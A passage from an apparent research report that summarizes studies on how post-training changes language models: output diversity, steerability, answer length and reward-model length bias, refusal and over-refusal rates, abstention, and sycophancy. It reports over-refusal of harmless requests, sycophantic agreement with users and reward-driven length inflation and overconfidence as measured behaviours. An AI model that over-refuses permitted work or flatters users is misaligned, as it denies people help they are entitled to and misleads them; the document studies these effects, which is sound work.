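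The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and either Meta or the Allen Institute post-trained them. The table compares base models with preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning). Differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more diversity after preference tuning.

| Kind of diversity | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Effective semantic diversity | +1.29 | +1.53 |
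| Semantic diversity, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.58 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.77 | +1.34 |

The last two rows are consistent with the Olmo 3 results. Semantic diversity fell for both stories and programs, while lexical diversity rose for stories and fell for programs. The first row seems to contradict the usual view that preference training makes outputs less diverse.

An invented example shows how all of these results can hold. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which eight work, and those eight do seven different things. After post-training, 24 of 32 programs work, and they do 12 different things. Distinct working programs, meaning those that do different things, have fallen from 88% to 50% of working programs but risen from 22% to 38% of all programs. The post-trained model produces more distinct working programs, even though a larger share of its working programs are repeats.

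Shypula and colleagues found that, among working programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models did. The gain in effective diversity came from the larger number of programs that worked. The result for programs is weakened by the pairwise version of the measure, which counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a mixture of successes and failures gets some credit. The version for stories doesn't do this, and its result went in the same direction.

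Karouzos and colleagues filtered for quality by measuring only correct answers. In Instruct, the semantic diversity of correct answers fell on all six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the overall drop that remained after filtering varied greatly between tasks. It was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where nearly all the lost variety had been among wrong answers.

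Whether post-training raises or lowers the number of different good answers depends largely on how often the base model fails. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 98% for Instruct, so training had a lot to add. On GSM8K, the base model already solved 95% of problems within 16 attempts. Correct answers per problem rose from about 8.5 in the base model to 15 in Think, but the effective number of different correct solutions fell from 1.7 to 1.3.

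This loss reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 answers per problem on GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model had less room to improve, but 16 nearly identical answers also provide little more information than one.

### Can the model still give the other answer?

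A narrow range of answers isn't necessarily a problem if the model can still give a different answer on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call this ability steerability and test what happens to it when training favours one side of a disagreement about values.

Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions covered six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, then tested the copies on new questions. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the requested side under both instructions.

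After SFT, Llama 3.1 could be steered on only 0.9% of questions, down from 88%. Without instructions, it chose the trained side every time. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, and on topics that Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. The formula for the optimal model does not predict this kind of spread, which also occurred with ChatGPT's goblins.

The models mostly failed to identify the opposing answer, rather than identifying it and still giving the trained one. When asked which answer matched a described view, Llama 3.1 was right about both sides on 76% of questions before training and 11% after. A short round of training on this recognition task raised recognition to 94% and steerability to 95%. By default, the model still chose the trained side on 90% of questions. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the ability hard to elicit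 without destroying it, although the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts.

The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, scores for answers in favour of the opposing side fell from 6.3 to 5.1, so the model that almost never picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

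DPO and RLHF also reduced steerability on the two-option questions, and stronger optimization reduced it faster. In free text, however, the RLHF models trained with the weakest optimization ended up less steerable than those trained with the strongest. The two-option results for RLHF are less reliable because many of these models put most of their probability on something other than the two permitted letters.

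On survey questions that divide American political and religious groups, SFT lowered steerability only from 46% to 31% for politics and from 42% to 32% for religion. Recognition rose from 13% to 33% for politics and from 14% to 19% for religion. The starting model was poor at matching answers to groups, and the training may have taught it something about those groups.

These experiments used a deliberately one-sided signal, and GPT-4.1 mini had already been through post-training, so they show the effect that one part of post-training can have rather than the effect of a typical full process. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who compared released instruction-tuned models with their base models and found the tuned models less steerable across a broad set of tasks.

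### Base rates by metric, stage and task

The ranges in the last column are for a fall, so a low figure means that the metric usually rises.

| Comparison | Metric and task | Record | Exceptions | Base rate for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to finished | Semantic, all answers | Fell on all 15 tasks in both Olmo 3 branches, and in Llama models | None in these studies | 85–95% |
| Base to finished | Lexical, stories and open-ended chat | Rose in Olmo 3; rose for stories in Llama models | A rise of only 0.01 on one instruction set | 10–25% |
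| Base to finished | Lexical, writing programs | Fell in Olmo 3 and Llama models | No clear change in Llama models after SFT alone | 70–90% |
| Base to finished | Logical, text and mathematics | Fell in 19 of 24 Olmo 3 comparisons | Four rises in Think, one in Instruct | 55–80% |
| Base to finished | Semantic, acceptable answers only | Fell on all six checkable tasks in Olmo 3 Instruct | Very small drop on HumanEval | 75–90% |
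| Base to finished | Different acceptable answers, out of all answers | Rose for programs and stories in Llama models | Fell on GSM8K in Olmo 3 | 15–35% |
| SFT on a base model | Semantic, all answers | Fell in Olmo 3, and for stories in Llama models | No clear change for Llama programs | 70–90% |
| DPO or RLHF after SFT | Semantic, all answers | Fell in 26 of 30 Olmo 3 comparisons, in Llama models and in Kirk's summaries | Four rises on mathematics and code | 80–95% |
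| RLVR after DPO | Semantic, all answers | Rose in Think, fell in Instruct | The branches disagree | 35–65% |
| Reinforcement learning on a base model | Semantic, all answers | Average fell on 12 of 15 Olmo 3 tasks | Small rises on two code tasks | 55–80% |
| Training toward one side of a value question | Steerability, two options | Fell in Llama, GPT and Gemma models | Much smaller loss in free text | 80–95% |

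The ranges are wider than the number of tasks would suggest, because all 15 tasks test the same few models. The top row's range is high because post-training recipes from two developers, Meta and the Allen Institute, gave the same result, and because the training objective favours concentration. The rows for single stages depend more on Olmo 3, and a recipe with broader SFT data or a reward for variety could easily give different results.

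A theory gains very little support from correctly predicting that a finished model's outputs will vary less in meaning. A prediction that the model's stories will vary less in wording would probably be wrong. If a researcher predicts only that "diversity" will fall, computes several scores and reports the one that fell, they have hardly tested the theory, because at least one score nearly always falls.

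## Does post-training make answers longer?

Length is easier to measure than diversity, because a researcher only has to count tokens. Longer answers are one of the best-known side effects of preference training. Answers usually get longer unless the developer corrects for length, and many developers now do, so a forecaster needs to know how a model was trained as well as how past models changed.

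A base model is a poor starting point for measuring changes in answer length, because the length of its output depends heavily on the prompt and the token limit. Most researchers instead start from a model that can already hold a conversation and measure how a further round of training changes the length of its answers.

### How length enters the reward

People who compare two answers tend to choose the longer one. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in three public preference datasets in *Rufus-Air*, an open post-training recipe from Amazon. The chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624 in the first dataset, 439 and 373 in the second, and 79 and 73 in the third. A reward model trained on such pairs will usually score longer answers higher, and training makes any trait that accompanies higher reward more common. Some of this preference is reasonable, because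 a longer answer can contain more useful information.

To test how much of RLHF's benefit came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained chat models with a reward that depended only on response length. This reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026). Automatic tests of chat quality also favoured longer answers, because the language models that judge them prefer length. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues published a version of the AlpacaEval test that removes the estimated effect of length from the judge's preferences. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the original.

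Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with three answers to each: a right answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184, and a right answer padded to about 477. A model with no length bias would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer was padded. An older model did no better than chance at choosing the short right answer over the wrong one, but usually chose the padded right answer over the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

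The training algorithm can also affect length. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. The standard version divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers get the same score but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the longer answer is penalized a tenth as much. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *R2PO* how this tends to make wrong answers longer. The same division gives each token of a short right answer more reinforcement than each token of a long one, so the overall effect on length depends on how often the model is right.

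### Chat answers with and without a correction

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured the effect of preference training on two sizes of Qwen3. Both models had already been post-trained, and both answered without hidden reasoning. They trained each model once with standard GRPO and once with a reward corrected for length, then tested it on two sets of chat prompts.

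| Model and training | Arena-Hard: tokens | Arena-Hard: score | AlpacaEval: tokens | AlpacaEval: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 1,139 | 66.6 | 737 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 2,374 | 85.8 | 1,993 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected | 1,377 | 85.9 | 859 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 1,171 | 77.2 | 778 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 2,343 | 90.6 | 1,670 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, corrected | 1,178 | 92.8 | 765 | 55.8 |

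Standard training doubled the length of the 8B model's Arena-Hard answers. Training with the corrected reward barely changed their length and raised the score slightly more than standard training did, so the improvement did not require longer answers. On AlpacaEval, standard training made the 4B model's answers 2.7 times as long and lowered its score.

The correction multiplies each reward by 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group). With α at 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. An answer that gets no reward for quality therefore gets none for being short. A simpler method subtracts a penalty for each token, but a model can then raise its reward by writing less, even if the answer is bad. In their tests, this shortcut lowered answer quality at every penalty strength they tried.

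The reward model in this experiment was one of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested. Its developers had selected its training data to avoid a preference for length, but answers still doubled in length. So a developer's effort to remove length bias from a reward model is weak evidence that answers will stay the same length. However, the reward model's behaviour on arithmetic may not carry over to chat.

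RLVR can leave length almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared a GRPO checkpoint from step 100 with a later one on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Right answers averaged 212 tokens at both checkpoints, while wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295. This fits the prediction that wrong answers will grow, but the models were right on more than 80% of such problems, so the increase comes from perhaps one or two dozen answers. The comparison also leaves out any change in the first 100 steps.

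### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Many products hide a reasoning model's reasoning from the user. The hidden reasoning and the visible answer can change length separately, so a forecaster who predicts that "responses will get longer" needs to specify which they mean.

Li and colleagues also used RLVR to train models that already wrote long reasoning, which makes up most of the tokens counted here. In eight comparisons on mathematics and programming, standard GRPO lengthened responses in the four where they started below 6,500 tokens and shortened them in the four where they started above 11,000. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, for example, the 7B model's responses fell from 13,213 tokens to 11,079 while its accuracy rose from 52% to 57%.

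The Rufus-Air recipe, which Chang and colleagues applied to a base model with 106 billion parameters, also moved length in both directions.

- In the reasoning stage, responses grew despite a length penalty. The share that ran into the token limit rose from about 3% to between 15% and 20%.
- In the coding stage, between 11% and 28% of responses reached the limit of 64,000 tokens, so the team doubled it.
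- In a stage that rewarded the model for following explicit instructions, some of which set length limits, the average response fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600.
- In a stage that trained the model to search the web, successful attempts shrank from 42,000 tokens to 33,000 at the median.

The visible answers got longer during SFT and the reinforcement learning stages that rewarded correct outcomes, but they did not become correspondingly more useful. Chang and colleagues therefore added a length penalty to the final RLHF stage, which reduced the reward for overlong answers when that reward was positive. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 83% to 89% for hard prompts and from 39% to 53% for creative writing. Chang and colleagues did not report a matching run without the penalty, so its effect on these scores is unknown.

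In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured only the visible answers. They gave 76 assistant models 304 prompts that need very little text, such as "Who wrote 1984?", and counted the characters beyond the shortest adequate answer. GPT-5.2 wrote about 87 extra characters with its reasoning mode off and 90 with it on, a difference well within the margin of error. So long hidden reasoning need not lead to a long answer.

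Newer models wrote slightly more unnecessary text, but the correlation with release date was 0.21 among the 57 models with known dates. Release date accounted for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation at least this strong would arise about 12% of the time if the two were unrelated. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the most concise of the 76 models.

The research group Epoch AI found much faster growth on benchmark questions. Its estimates, cited by DatologyAI, are that average output length grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without a reasoning mode and fivefold a year for reasoning models. The two findings are compatible, because a model has more reason to write out its working on a hard benchmark question than on a question about an author's name. Neither isolates the effect of post-training, since successive releases also differ in their pretraining.

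### A length penalty can change other traits

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that penalizing length can make a model overconfident. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated each setting four times. With the strongest penalty, the average response was 170 tokens long, down from 204 with no penalty. Average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

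In the runs without a length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy ended where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. Confidence probably rose because reward models already score expressions of doubt low, and a length penalty lowers the score further for the extra words. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking them fell by an average of 22.6%. The penalty on expressions of doubt does not explain why trivia accuracy fell so far when responses became only 17% shorter.

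Lamparth and colleagues call this effect "reward bias substitution", meaning that correcting one bias shifts the pressure of training onto another trait that the reward also favours. A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. When eight models replied to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the Llama experiment.

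Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same test results can accompany a successful correction or a harmful substitution, depending on which model is then trained with the reward. They also re-examined a published correction for length. When they pooled answers to many prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models gave longer answers lower scores after the correction.

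None of the 30 published corrections in the survey included the measurements needed to rule out substitution, and none of the studies measured the trained model's confidence. This matters when scoring predictions about calibration, because if a developer penalizes length and the model becomes overconfident, the result will seem to confirm a theory that preference training itself causes overconfidence, which it did not do in the Llama experiment.

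### Style is harder to predict than length

Em dash use varies so much between companies that a general forecast is little better than a guess. *The Last Fingerprint* measured it in essays by twelve finished models from five companies. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 3.5, while two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1.

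Among OpenAI's models, the rate also rose from 4.1 in GPT-4o to 10.6 in GPT-4.1, then fell to 1.4 in GPT-5.4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

The study compares a base model with its instruct version only once, in a small test of Llama 3.1 8B, where both em dashes and markdown fell. When both versions ran on the same computer, the base model used 3.4 markdown features per thousand words and the instruct version used 0.5. The instruct version used 1.9 when run through a commercial service. Markdown fell either way, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

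The study had no OpenAI base model to test, so it infers that OpenAI's post-training raised the rate of em dashes from differences between companies, assuming they all train on similar text. The study acknowledges that its theory is difficult to test, because the theory can explain a high rate as post-training amplifying the habit and a low rate as post-training suppressing it. With one measured fall and no measured rise, a base rate of 30% to 70% for "post-training increases em dashes" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

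Broader features of style may be more consistent. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of various English texts and compared their continuations with the originals. Most models wrote denser, more informational and less conversational prose than the human writers. They also referred to things more explicitly, relying less on the reader's knowledge of the situation. The comparison is with human writing, so these differences could come from pretraining, post-training or the instructions in the prompt.

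### Base rates with and without a length control

The ranges in the last column are for an increase relative to the model at the start of that round of training.

| Training | What the tokens include | Record | Base rate for "longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, no length control | Visible answer | Rose in all four Qwen3 comparisons | 75–90% |
| RLHF with a length control | Visible answer | Qwen3-8B within 2% of its starting length; Qwen3-4B 17–21% longer | 35–65% |
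| RLVR, no length control | Mostly reasoning | Rose in four of eight comparisons by Li and colleagues, and in Rufus-Air's coding stage; little change on grade-school mathematics | 45–70% |
| RLVR with a length control | Mostly reasoning | Fell in all eight comparisons by Li and colleagues; rose in Rufus-Air's reasoning stage | 10–30% |

These few published cases are not a systematic sample, and several involve the same model at two sizes or on two benchmarks. The first range is high despite the small number of models because all three preference datasets favour longer answers and the earlier work on RLHF found the same effect. The last range may be too low for ordinary practice because most of its cases come from a paper that introduces a method for shortening responses.

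On Arena-Hard, the corrected Qwen3-4B wrote answers that were 21% longer than those of the model it started from, but 42% shorter than those of the same model after standard training.

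## Does post-training make models refuse more?

A model may refuse a harmful request, refuse a harmless one by mistake (over-refusal), or decline to answer because it lacks the information (abstention). An overall refusal rate mixes these three cases, and post-training affects them differently. Refusals of harmful requests rise because safety fine-tuning is meant to raise them, so predicting the rise earns almost no credit. Changes in over-refusal and abstention are harder to predict.

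### What counts as a refusal

Researchers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", which can overcount or undercount them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, with two other models judging each reply. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Anthropic's Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because that model tends to decline in a conversational way. GPT-5 mini therefore refused nearly five times as often as Opus 5 by phrase matching, but less than twice as often according to the judges.

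Phrase matching also does not distinguish between reasons for refusing. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how offensive a text was. The study counted it as a refusal whether a model replied that an AI has no opinions, that such judgements are inappropriate, or that it needed more context. The last reply is closer to abstention than to a safety refusal.

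### Harmful requests

Developers put refusals of harmful requests into the fine-tuning data and test for them before release. If refusals did not rise, most developers would change the training and try again, so by the time a model is released, its developer has usually confirmed that they did. At a base rate of 95%, correctly predicting the rise can multiply a theory's odds by at most about 1.05.

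That base rate applies only when comparing a base model with its finished version. Refusals of harmful requests often fall from one release to the next. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave four commercial models, and later their successors, the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to draw out harmful answers. Outright refusals fell substantially from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. They fell slightly between two of Mistral's Pixtral models and rose between two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

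A model that refuses less is not necessarily less safe, because it can respond harmlessly without refusing. But human raters found harmful responses more often in the newer GPT and Claude models, so harmful responses replaced some of the refusals.

### Refusals lost to unrelated training

Refusals can also fall during post-training that has nothing to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made two near-identical models from one partly trained copy of OLMo 2 1B by training each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the original had already been trained on. One got ordinary web text, and the other got safety text that described harmful requests and criticized unsafe answers to them. Both then went through the same SFT, which trained them to refuse. Afterwards, the two models were within about one percentage point of each other on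 refusals, general ability and following instructions.

Lu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach both twins to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 16.9 points in the web-text twin and 6.1 points in the safety-text twin, averaged over three runs. DPO on general preference data cut refusals more, by 32.2 and 24.0 points respectively.

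As with ChatGPT's goblins, training on some prompts changed the response to others. Predicting a fall would have been right for both twins, but predicting which twin's score would fall less is a harder test of a theory, because their scores after SFT didn't indicate which one it would be.

The safety-text twin kept more of its refusals, but it also refused more harmless requests. The twins' responses showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness, as rated by a classifier. The safety text therefore preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than an ability to recognize harm.

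This result comes from very small models at an early point in pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the twins' losses under DPO differed by only about half a point. Unrelated training also doesn't always make a model less safe. The safety score of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B rose during longer reinforcement learning on other domains.

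### Harmless requests

Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse either more or fewer harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If training makes it more cautious about everything, those rates might become 95% and 30%. If training makes it better at telling the two kinds apart, they might become 95% and 5%.

Post-training is almost certain to increase over-refusal relative to the base model, which has little to begin with because it has never been trained to refuse. Among post-trained models, those that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study introducing OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 test prompts, found this pattern across 32 models. The pattern also holds across Jordan's six models, where the rank correlation between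 refusal rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and FalseReject, a set of harmless ones, is 0.83.

A pattern that holds across models may not hold from one release to the next. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested several generations of three open model families on harmless tasks, using prompts that assigned the model a persona, such as a woman or a Muslim. On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate was 87% for Llama 2 13B, 23% for Llama 3 8B, 6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. The rate for Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model fell from 17% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.4% to 2.1% in version 2, then fell to 0.2%.

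By contrast, refusal rates rose between generations of Google's Gemma, from less than 0.2% for both first-generation models to between 2% and 13% for the three Gemma 2 models. The rise depended on the personas. Without a persona, the Gemma 2 model with the highest rate almost never refused, so a study that used plain prompts would have found little or no change.

The falls in Llama and Qwen are probably deliberate corrections. Weidener and colleagues note that developers now compete openly on low false-refusal rates. But the rate does not fall with every release. Google DeepMind's model cards, which are short public summaries of a model's design and tests, report the change in "unjustified refusals". *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a fall of 0.08 percentage points from the previous Pro model. Three later cards report rises, each from the previous Flash model: 0.25 points in *Gemini 3.6 Flash*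 (2026), 0.84 in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and 1.1 in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

The smallest of these changes may be noise, since Google DeepMind says it expects its automated tests to vary somewhat. The rise in 3.6 Flash came even though the company had trained that model to minimize refusals of beneficial requests. In 3.7 Flash, safety policy violations in text also rose, by 1.17 points. Greater caution should have reduced these violations, so it would not explain the results alone.

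Anthropic's recent models have also moved in both directions. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused harmless ones more often too, which looks like general caution. It also found that Opus 5 still responded safely to harmful single requests in its broader safety tests, while having one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model.

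### Old tests and new ones

A change in over-refusal can show up on one test but not on another. XSTest, the first dedicated over-refusal benchmark, contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The table shows how often Jordan's six models refused prompts from XSTest and other test sets.

| Test set | Kind of prompt | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 0.4% | 2.8% |
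| OKTest | Harmless | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 59.7% | 98.4% |

XSTest is nearly saturated. A rate of 0.4% is one refusal in 250 prompts, so a successor could improve by at most one prompt. A prediction that the next release will over-refuse less could therefore be correct even if the XSTest score doesn't visibly change. FalseReject leaves much more room for improvement, since even the lowest rate represents about 180 refusals.

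A researcher who tested early models on XSTest and recent ones on FalseReject might conclude that over-refusal had grown, when only the prompts had become harder.

### Blocks by an outside filter

A refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than the language model. Many companies run one to block some requests before or during the response. On Jordan's prompts, Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals, and a classifier stopped it another 794 times. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Haiku 4.5, from the same company, had no such input blocks.

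Counting only written refusals can also mislead. Opus 5 had the lowest written refusal rate of the six on HarmBench, 59.7%, but the filter blocked another 34.6% of the prompts, so 94.3% went unanswered.

A study of biology questions by Weidener and colleagues shows how filters complicate comparisons between releases. In May 2026, they gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. Each set of three requests described the same task with a harmless target, a riskier one and a tightly regulated one. The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To measure how well each model distinguished the risks, they subtracted its refusal rate for harmless targets from its rate for the riskiest. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 79 percentage points, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

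This difference was 65% smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, and Opus 4.7 was no better at detecting the riskiest requests. That suggests it refused more of the harmless ones. But 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models received the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the pattern to the company's service rather than to the models' weights. The change may therefore have come from a new filter rather than post-training.

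Refusals by a model and refusals by its filters can differ widely, as they do for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the model itself very rarely over-refuses prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that evaluators counted about 35% of tasks as refused on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and an older model took over partway through. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adjusted the filters so that they block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch. A company can make such a change without retraining the model, so a theory about post-training should not get credit for predicting it.

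### Abstaining when evidence is missing

Some harmless questions can't be answered from the information given, so the best response is to decline. Nothing in ordinary post-training consistently encourages this. Rewards for correct answers favour guessing, and reward models tend to give low scores to expressions of doubt. But developers can encourage models to decline such questions by including examples of abstention in the training data.

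*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) tested the effect of deliberate training on three models that accept images as well as text. It compared each model with versions trained on 10,000 examples by SFT, DPO or one of two related preference methods, ORPO and SimPO. The test used 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying picture. The table shows how often each version declined to answer.

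| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

Refusals rose in all 12 cases, as expected from training meant to raise them, but the size of the rise varied widely. DPO raised refusals by 54 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but by less than 5 in InternVL3-8B, where SimPO raised them by only about 1 point. A theory that predicted which method would work on which model would deserve far more credit than one that predicted only a rise.

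A higher refusal rate also does not show that a model has learned to notice missing evidence. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 312 questions, pointing to a problem with the evidence or the question in 220 cases and giving no clear reason in the other 92. After training, some responses contained both a refusal and an attempted answer, including up to a third of InternVL3-2B's responses after ORPO. None of the trained models declined a simple request to describe a picture, so the training did not make them refuse everything, but this does not show how they would treat a hard question that the picture does answer.

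An instruction in the prompt can change a model's refusal rate more than training does. When Suresh and colleagues told the original InternVL3-8B to decline if the picture held too little evidence, its refusal rate rose from 26.6% to 65.4%. Without that instruction, the refusal rates of the versions trained with DPO and SimPO stayed near 30%.

### A tally by type and comparison

The ranges in the last column are for a rise in refusals.

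| Type of refusal | Comparison | Record | Base rate for "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Base to finished | The aim of safety fine-tuning; unsafe answers fell in both main Olmo 3 branches | 90–98% |
| Harmful requests | Release to successor | Rose in Qwen and, for coding requests, in Claude Sonnet 5; fell in earlier GPT, Claude and Pixtral releases | 30–60% |
| Harmful requests | Before and after training without a safety goal | Fell in small OLMo 2 and Pythia models; the safety score rose in Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 15–40% |
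| Harmless requests | Base to finished | Few refusals to lose in the base model | 80–95% |
| Harmless requests | Release to successor | Fell in Llama and in the larger Qwen model; rose in Gemma 2, three Gemini Flash models and Claude Sonnet 5 | 35–65% |
| Missing evidence | Before and after training to abstain | Rose in all 12 cases, across three models | 85–95% |
| Missing evidence | Before and after ordinary post-training | No direct comparison in these studies; the incentives conflict | 30–65% |

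The two base-to-finished ranges are based less on a count of published cases than on what developers train for and how little base models refuse. The range for training without a safety goal is wide because the falls in refusal come from models with about a billion parameters, while the exception comes from a much larger model. The exception was also measured with a safety score rather than a count of refusals.

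For releases, the range for harmless requests is centred on 50% because the record differs by company. Meta's refusal rate on these requests fell with each generation, while most of Google's recent changes were small increases. A forecaster who knows the company and whether its last model drew complaints about over-refusal can probably make a better estimate than 50%.

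## What does post-training do to a model's opinions, agreement with users and claims about itself?

Theories about a language model's character predict that post-training will make the model more eager to agree, shift its politics or values, or stop it from describing itself as conscious, and rarely concern response length or refusals. Base rates for agreement, opinions and self-description are the least settled, because small changes in a test can reverse the result and most of the evidence comes from the same few open models.

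This work follows the approach Perez and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their test of sycophancy, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's beliefs, so a model that ignored the description would score about 50%.

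*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting early findings. Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in Google's larger base models, but instruction tuning increased it. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist then tested OpenAI models on some of Perez's questions and found little or no sycophancy in the base models but clear sycophancy in the later instruction-tuned ones.

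### Agreement from stage to stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of models from every training stage of three open families (SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3). The first uses Perez's questions. In the second, a user disputes the model's correct answers to mathematics and medical questions, starting with simple disagreement and ending with a citation. In the third, people ask for advice, and a judge model checks whether the reply validates their feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

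| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
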